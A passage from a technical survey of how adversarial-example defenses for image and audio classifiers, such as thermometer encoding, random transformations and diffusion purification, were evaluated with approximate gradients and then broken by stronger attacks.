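| Encoding and adversarial training | Transfer from another model | 0.031 | 67% |
| Encoding and adversarial training | Surrogate | 0.031 | 30% |
| Adversarial training alone | PGD | 0.031 | 47% |

The encoding alone gave no measurable protection over a standard model. With 16 levels and a budget of 0.015, an attacker could change the codes of only about 45% of evenly spread values, but that was enough to reduce accuracy to 1%.

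Neither paper isolates what made LS-PGA so much weaker, but its mixed codes are one likely reason. The classifier might give a wrong answer when the seventh bit is 0.4, then a correct one when the attack replaces 0.4 with 0 at the end. The surrogate attack avoids this by running the real encoding forward. The number of steps may also have contributed, since Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks for at least 100 iterations.

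### The warning in the original results

The original evaluation contained evidence against the 80% figure. Buckman and colleagues made adversarial examples on an adversarially trained network without the encoding and tested them on the encoded network. It classified 67% of them correctly, so these images fooled it more often than a white-box attack designed for the encoding.

The encoded model's true robust accuracy was therefore at most 67%, and LS-PGA had missed adversarial examples for at least 13% of the test images.

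The workshop version checked whether LS-PGA needed more steps and found that going beyond 40 made no difference on MNIST. This suggests that the attack had converged there, but an attack can converge on a poor solution if its gradients are misleading.

### Training against a weak attack

Adversarial training is meant to lower the highest loss within the budget, but it uses only the images the attack finds. If LS-PGA misses the worst images, training never corrects the network's mistakes on them. Training can also lower the loss by making LS-PGA fail more often, without making the network more robust.

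Athalye and colleagues attribute the fall from 80% to 30% to the first of these reasons, that the model had trained against a comparatively weak attack and could not withstand a stronger one. Ordinary adversarial training uses PGD with exact gradients, so the network learns from harder examples.

The workshop version reported that encoded networks became robust sooner during training than ordinary ones. This might be an advantage of the encoding, or the attack might have been weak and so quicker to learn to resist.

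The two models also trained against different attacks, so the gap between 30% and 47% does not prove that the encoding itself does harm. Training an encoded network against the surrogate attack would separate the two effects. The 30% is only an upper bound, and a surrogate that accounts for the next bit might lower it.

### An attack that needs no surrogate for the encoding

In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) attacked the same adversarially trained model using only its logits, the class scores before softmax. They added random noise of several strengths to the test images, recorded the model's logits, and trained ordinary networks to reproduce them. These substitute networks take pixel values as input, so their gradients have one entry per value and there are no longer ten to combine. The noise moves pixel values across thresholds, so the substitutes learn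 how the logits change at those crossings.

The attacker then searches for adversarial examples on the substitutes and checks each candidate on the real model. With four substitutes, Hashemi and colleagues succeeded on all 100 images they tried, taking about 69 seconds per image. With one substitute, they succeeded on 96% to 99%.

These results show that an attacker can find misclassified images without knowing that the model uses an encoding, but the attack had no fixed budget, so they do not show that the 30% figure is too high. The average Euclidean distance from the original images was 2.79, while changing all 3,072 values by 0.031 gives a distance of only 1.72.

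### Later encodings

Buckman and colleagues do not appear to have published a rebuttal. In slides for a talk on their paper, Athalye and colleagues say they reproduced the original claims against the original attacks and showed their results to the defenses' authors. In the paper, they also thank Aurko Roy, a co-author of the thermometer paper, for discussing the defenses.

*Spartan Networks* (2018) builds on thermometer encoding by learning the thresholds during training instead of spacing them evenly, and aims to keep as little information about the input as the task allows. Learning the thresholds addresses a weakness that Chen and colleagues identified in both bit-depth reduction and thermometer encoding, whose levels ignore how pixel values are distributed. But Chen and colleagues' own fitted levels helped little on CIFAR-10, and learned thresholds involve the same trade-off between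 accuracy and robustness.

*Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) returns to rounding each pixel to a single number and combines this with a binarized network. According to the paper, this combination can make adversarial training unnecessary for some perturbation sizes. Testing that claim requires one substitute derivative for the pixel rounding and another for the binary neurons. It also requires scaling the logits, because Gupta and Ajanthan found that unscaled logits alone can make a binarized network look robust.

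## Random transformations and purifiers

Thermometer encoding changes an image's shape, so the identity can't serve as its backward pass. Many other defenses return an image of the original size but shift its pixels, add noise to it or redraw it with a generative model. The identity backward pass runs on all of them, but it assumes that each output pixel responds to the input pixel in the same position, which can be far from true for these defenses.

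### Avoiding a long computation

PixelDefend uses PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, to search for a more probable image near the input. PixelDefend's designers measured 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 with an ordinary classifier. They dismissed attacks on the whole defended model because backpropagating through every step would take a lot of computation and the gradient would vanish.

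A purifier that runs many steps can make the gradient vanish or explode, whereas rounding blocks it with a single zero derivative. If each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, only about 0.003% of it remains, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold. The identity backward pass replaces the product of all these factors with 1.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid this computation and reduced accuracy from 95% to 9% at the same budget. They ran the attack on PixelCNN++, a related model with published weights, so the comparison with the original 46% is not exact. They also put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier and found that it added no robustness.

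### When pixels move

The identity backward pass gives the wrong gradient when a preprocessor shifts an image by one pixel. Suppose the preprocessor moves a row of four pixels one place to the left and fills the gap with 0, so that z = (x₂, x₃, x₄, 0), and the classifier's gradient with respect to z is (2, −1, 3, −2).

| Input pixel | Where the classifier receives it | Identity's gradient | Exact gradient |
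|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Nowhere | 2 | 0 |
| x₂ | Position 1 | −1 | 2 |
| x₃ | Position 2 | 3 | −1 |
| x₄ | Position 3 | −2 | 3 |

If the attacker changes each pixel by 0.03 in the direction of the exact gradient, the loss rises by 0.18. The identity's gradient has the wrong sign for every pixel that reaches the classifier, so the loss falls by 0.18 instead. The identity weakens the attack less where neighboring entries of the gradient have the same sign.

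A crop moves different pixels by different distances. Suppose it keeps the central 200 by 200 pixels of a 224 by 224 image and enlarges them to full size. The center stays in place, but the pixels at the edge of the output come from 12 pixels further in. The identity is therefore about right in the middle of the image and increasingly wrong toward the edges. It also assigns gradients to the removed border, about 20% of the image.

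Shifting, cropping and resizing have exact gradients, so an attacker does not need the identity backward pass for them. One 2018 defense randomly resizes each image and pads it with zeros. Its designers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy on images that the classifier had originally labeled correctly, and they considered attacking over many more random patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues differentiated through the resizing and averaged over random draws with EOT. At ε = 0.031, accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image on all ten random draws.

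### Three gradients for the same random defense

Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff and colleagues published in 2019, applies a random selection of image transformations in random order, including blurs, noise, color changes, JPEG compression, crops and swirls. Raff and colleagues reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defenses. Their attack used a separate learned surrogate network for each transformation.

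Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner tested that choice in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. They rebuilt BaRT, because its designers could not release the code or weights, and attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each draw applied ten transformations. In the full version these came from 26 types, and in a second version they came only from the 21 types that the researchers could differentiate. Those 21 include JPEG compression and color-depth reduction, where Shin and Song's cubic replaces rounding in both the forward and backward passes.

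Every attack used EOT and 40 PGD steps on 1,000 images, with a budget of 16/255. The table shows the accuracy that remained.

| Backward pass | Differentiable types only | Full defense |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.43% | 88.10% |
| Learned surrogates | 65.28% | 52.32% |
| Identity | 41.25% | 36.49% |
| Exact gradients | 26.06% | – |
| Exact where possible, learned surrogates elsewhere | – | 25.24% |

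When the defense used only differentiable transformations, using the identity backward pass in the attack overestimated robust accuracy by 15 percentage points compared with using exact gradients, and using learned surrogates overestimated it by 39. The best attack on the full defense left about the same accuracy as the exact-gradient attack on the differentiable-only version, so the non-differentiable transformations added no measurable protection.

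The identity probably did fairly well because most of these transformations leave pixels in place, and for added noise its derivative of 1 is exact. The crop and the swirl are the main transformations that move pixels. They may also explain why the identity and the learned surrogates both did worse against the smaller version. Ten types drawn from its 21 include at least one of those two 74% of the time, compared with 63% for ten drawn from the larger version's 26.

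### Why the learned surrogates failed

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner offered four explanations but did not test them separately. The clearest is that the surrogate networks could not represent some transformations. Each network had five convolutional layers that reached two pixels in every direction and one that reached one pixel, so an output pixel in the 224-pixel-wide images could depend only on input pixels up to 11 pixels away. In the crop above, the edge pixels come from 12 pixels away, and a crop taken from a corner can move pixels much further.

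Training may also have stopped at a poor solution. All the networks had a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, that still allows a typical error of 0.1, or about 25/255, which is larger than the attack's budget. An error of that size does not determine the error in the derivative, but it allows a large one.

The other two explanations concern how the attack combines the networks. The researchers trained each network on untransformed images, as Raff and colleagues had, but during an attack most networks receive images that earlier transformations have changed. The attack also backpropagates through a chain of transformations, so one bad derivative can spoil the whole gradient.

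The researchers recommend that designers of random defenses use only differentiable transformations, so that others can evaluate them reliably.

### Exact gradients with too much noise

Exact gradients do not guarantee a strong attack on a random defense. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner also built a defense from differentiable transformations and tuned it for robustness. It kept 70.79% accuracy on Imagenette under a standard EOT attack with exact gradients. The gradients varied so much between random draws of the transformations that their average was unreliable.

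Using the same order of transformations for all the draws in a step reduced accuracy to 51.44%. The researchers then changed the loss to use the average logits, gave more weight to gradients that bypass some of the classifier's layers, and added momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. These changes reduced accuracy to 6.34%. On CIFAR-10, the same changes reduced accuracy only from 33.83% to 29.91%.

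An evaluation that combines the identity with EOT can therefore fail because the identity gives the wrong direction on average, and more draws will not fix that. The average can also be too noisy, a problem that may remain even with a better derivative.

### How diffusion purification works

Diffusion purification adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. The first stage computes

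xₜ = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · n

where n is Gaussian noise and ᾱ falls from 1 toward 0 as the noise level t rises. In the second stage, a neural network removes the noise over many small steps and produces a new image for the classifier. The designer hopes that the noise will drown out the attacker's changes and that the network will restore only what belongs in a natural image. Too little noise leaves the attack intact, and too much destroys the content of the image.

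The best-known version, DiffPure (2022), uses noise level 100 on CIFAR-10. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) describes the common schedule of 1,000 levels. With that schedule, ᾱ is about 0.90 at level 100. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 inside the diffusion model, as is usual, the standard deviation of the noise is more than five times the largest change an attacker can make with a budget of 8/255.

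The noise alone is not enough to hide the attack, because random changes mostly cancel. In the linear classifier described at the start, with 3,072 weights of size m, the noise typically shifts the total by about 9m, while the attacker shifts it by about 96m. The defense therefore depends on the denoising network to discard the attacker's changes, and the attacker needs to know how that network responds to them.

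### Why evaluators used the identity

Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, which can take more memory than a graphics processor has. According to Lee and Kim, most designers of these defenses therefore treated BPDA as the strongest white-box attack available. With the identity, the attacker runs the random purifier n times, which gives images z₁ to zₙ, and averages the classifier's gradients at those images:

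∇ₓ E[L(g(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ)

The identity backward pass does not require storing anything for the purifier. Its justification is again closeness. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the method assumes that purification brings adversarial examples close to clean data.

The DiffPure paper computed gradients through the purifier with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation backward in time instead of storing intermediate results. The gradients are exact in theory, but in practice their accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

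### What better gradients found

Lee and Kim backpropagated through the whole defense when memory allowed. Otherwise, they used a "surrogate process" that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps, so the attacker can backpropagate through it directly. The resulting gradient is approximate, but it comes from the purifier's own network.

The table gives the accuracy each defense kept on CIFAR-10 under attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255. ADP, DiffPure and GDMP use diffusion or closely related models, while DISCO restores images with a different kind of network.

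| Defense | BPDA | Direct or surrogate-process gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

BPDA overstated every defense's robust accuracy by at least 33 points. The adjoint method was not much better against DiffPure, giving a robust accuracy of 74.38%. The result also depended on the attack. With the improved gradients, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under the standard AutoAttack suite and 46.84% under PGD with EOT.

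Later attacks lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy slightly further. *ADBM* (2024) lists it as 71.29% in the original paper, 51.13% with Lee and Kim's method and 45.83% with a new attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) had reduced the memory needed to backpropagate through the purifier by splitting its computation into segments and handling them one at a time.

By 2026, memory was a much weaker reason to avoid exact gradients. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes an attack that runs the purifier forward without storing the full record of its computation, then recomputes the part it needs for each step during the backward pass. This requires extra computation, but memory use does not grow with the number of purification steps.

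### Why the identity misses these attacks

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes the failure of the identity backward pass on diffusion purifiers to how much they change the image. Blurring and JPEG leave clean images almost unchanged, so the identity works reasonably well for them, but diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images.

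Distance is only part of the explanation, because an attack depends on how the purifier's output responds to a perturbation. The same paper maps how purified images respond to small changes in the input and finds that purifiers rarely undo a perturbation. In many regions they turn it into a consistent change in some other direction. An ideal purifier's output would not change at all. A purifier that redirects changes can still be attacked, but only by someone who knows where the changes will go, and the identity backward pass does not provide that information.

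In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) reach a compatible conclusion from theory. They prove that a gradient attack on the full system effectively targets the diffusion model instead of the classifier, so the purifier itself produces adversarial images. They attribute the high accuracies in earlier papers partly to inaccurate gradients.

### One random draw or many

The other cause that Kassis and colleagues identify, unrelated to derivatives, is that most evaluations purify each adversarial image only once before checking the answer. If a defended model classifies a certain image correctly on 80% of draws, its average score on such a test is 80%. But an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of getting at least one wrong answer. *DiffBreak* reports that diffusion purification collapses as a defense once an evaluation accounts for randomness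 and resubmission. How much this matters depends on the threat model, because some systems do not allow repeated attempts.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, make the same point about resubmission and also question the averaging in EOT. If raising a pixel's value increases the loss on half the draws and lowers it equally on the other half, the average gradient is zero and EOT does not change the pixel. An attacker who targets only the first half can make the model wrong on those draws, which is enough if the attacker can retry. Their attack therefore selects vulnerable purifications instead of averaging over all of them.

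### Recent evaluations with both gradients

Papers on new purifiers still report attacks that combine the identity backward pass with EOT, partly for comparison with older results. Including these attacks does little harm when the paper also reports one with a better gradient. *TARO* (2026), for instance, tests its diffusion-based purifier with 50 steps of BPDA and 15 draws per step, and with a separate PGD attack that uses EOT.

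*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* allows the most direct comparison. The method adds less noise to images that look clean and more to images that look perturbed. The researchers added it to DiffPure, GDMP and GNS (Lee and Kim's purifier), and attacked each version with both kinds of gradient on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Purifier | No attack | Identity with EOT | Surrogate process with EOT |
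|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.71% | 81.90% | 47.98% |
| DiffPure, noise set per image | 93.29% | 82.10% | 48.63% |
| GDMP | 92.45% | 79.88% | 36.72% |
| GDMP, noise set per image | 94.08% | 80.99% | 40.95% |
| GNS | 90.10% | 88.40% | 56.05% |
| GNS, noise set per image | 93.55% | 87.30% | 56.45% |

Against the original GNS, the identity attack lowered the model's accuracy by less than two points, so it found almost no adversarial examples. The right-hand column is better evidence. It supports the claim that setting the noise per image improves clean accuracy without reducing robustness, but it gives little evidence of added robustness except for GDMP, since the gains for DiffPure and GNS are about the size of the variation between runs. Three further attacks, including DiffAttack, gave broadly similar comparisons.

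### A purifier tested only with the identity

*PurSAMERE* is a purifier that uses no fresh randomness at test time. It searches near the input for an image that a generative model can reconstruct well from noisy copies. Its designers made it deterministic so that an attacker would not need EOT and the measured accuracy would be more reliable. They also give the attacker the random seed.

The paper's white-box tests use only the identity as the backward pass. The paper describes the purifier as "not readily differentiable" because of its clipping, projection and iterative optimization. Clipping and projection have derivatives almost everywhere, so the real difficulty is the optimization. It runs for 232 iterations, each of which follows a gradient, so differentiating it requires derivatives of those gradients. As with PixelDefend, the derivative exists but takes a long time and a lot of computation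 to calculate.

At its strongest setting, the defense kept 84.17% accuracy against an attack that ignored the purifier and 69.08% against a 20-step attack that used the identity as the purifier's backward pass. The identity therefore gave the attack useful information. Accuracy was 67.9% when the attack ran for 200 steps on 1,000 images, so the extra steps made little difference.

The identity may still be a poor approximation at this setting, because the purifier can move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 3, while an attacker who changes every value by 8/255 moves it by only 1.74. When the designers reduced the purifier's limit from 3 to 2.5 and then to 2, accuracy under the identity attack fell from 69.08% to 63.35% and then to 48.17%. The experiment cannot show whether accuracy fell because the lower limit weakened the purifier or because it made the identity a better approximation.

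The comparison with other defenses is also doubtful. The paper lists DiffPure at 42.2% under what it labels BPDA with EOT, a figure taken from *ADBM*. Two other papers measured about 82% for DiffPure with BPDA and EOT at the same budget. The lower figure almost certainly comes from an attack with better gradients, so the table compares DiffPure under a strong attack with PurSAMERE under a weaker one. An attack through the optimization might lower PurSAMERE's 69.08% considerably.

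### When the identity finds more than exact gradients

The evaluation of *DIGN* relies mainly on exact gradients. The defense adds noise to the image, filters it 50 times and passes it to a classifier with added layers trained to cope with noise. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 82.31% on clean images and 79.57% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 with exact gradients and EOT.

The attack that used the identity for the filter did better, at 75.81%, probably because it searched with the noise turned off. Without the filter, the exact gradients from two random draws are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.00095. If the gradients have similar lengths, the component they share makes up only about a thousandth of each one's squared length. The average of 20 draws would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.14 to the true average gradient, and reaching 0.7 would take about 1,000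 draws.

Without the filter, accuracy fell from 74.90% with 5 draws to 68.67% with 30, the most the designers tested, and was still declining. With the filter, accuracy fell by less than one point, which they take as evidence that filtering adds robustness. The small drop could also mean that the filter makes the shared direction harder to find.

The score-based attack, at 75.69%, did about as well as the identity attack and better than exact-gradient PGD. Because the first two attacks search very differently, their similar results give the designers' claim some support. But a score-based attack outperforming a white-box one is also a warning sign of masked gradients. An exact-gradient attack with the noise switched off would show whether the identity backward pass contributed anything.

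### Purifying audio

*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* uses the identity as the backward pass because backpropagating through a diffusion process is computationally demanding. The paper's defense protects systems that tell real speech from synthetic speech. It purifies a recording lightly, measures how much the detector's score changes, and applies strong purification only if the change is large. Otherwise the detector receives the original recording.

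The adaptive attack averages over 8 draws for 20 steps, on 120 synthetic and 120 real recordings. It follows earlier evaluations of random purifiers. Each defense's score is the sum of its error rates on clean recordings and under attack, so lower is better.

| Detector | This defense, attacks that ignore it | This defense, identity attack | DiffPure, identity attack | Best simple transformation, identity attack |
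|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 5.61% | 25.00% | Above 25% | 20.00% |
| RawGAT-ST | 5.18% | 14.17% | 18.33% | 15.83% |

The defense looked much weaker against the identity attack than in the ordinary tests, although those tests used more recordings and averaged three kinds of attack. The identity's derivative is exact for recordings that the defense passes through unchanged. But it doesn't directly show the attacker how to keep a recording below the threshold for strong purification, because whether the recording stays below it depends on how the light purification responds.

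The comparison with simple transformations is less reliable. The best transformation on AASIST rounds the audio signal, and the identity approximates rounding much better than it approximates diffusion. The same attack is therefore probably closer to full strength against rounding than against the purifier. On RawGAT-ST, the purifier leads the best transformation by 1.66 points, or two recordings out of 120. A better gradient through the diffusion model could easily reverse that order.
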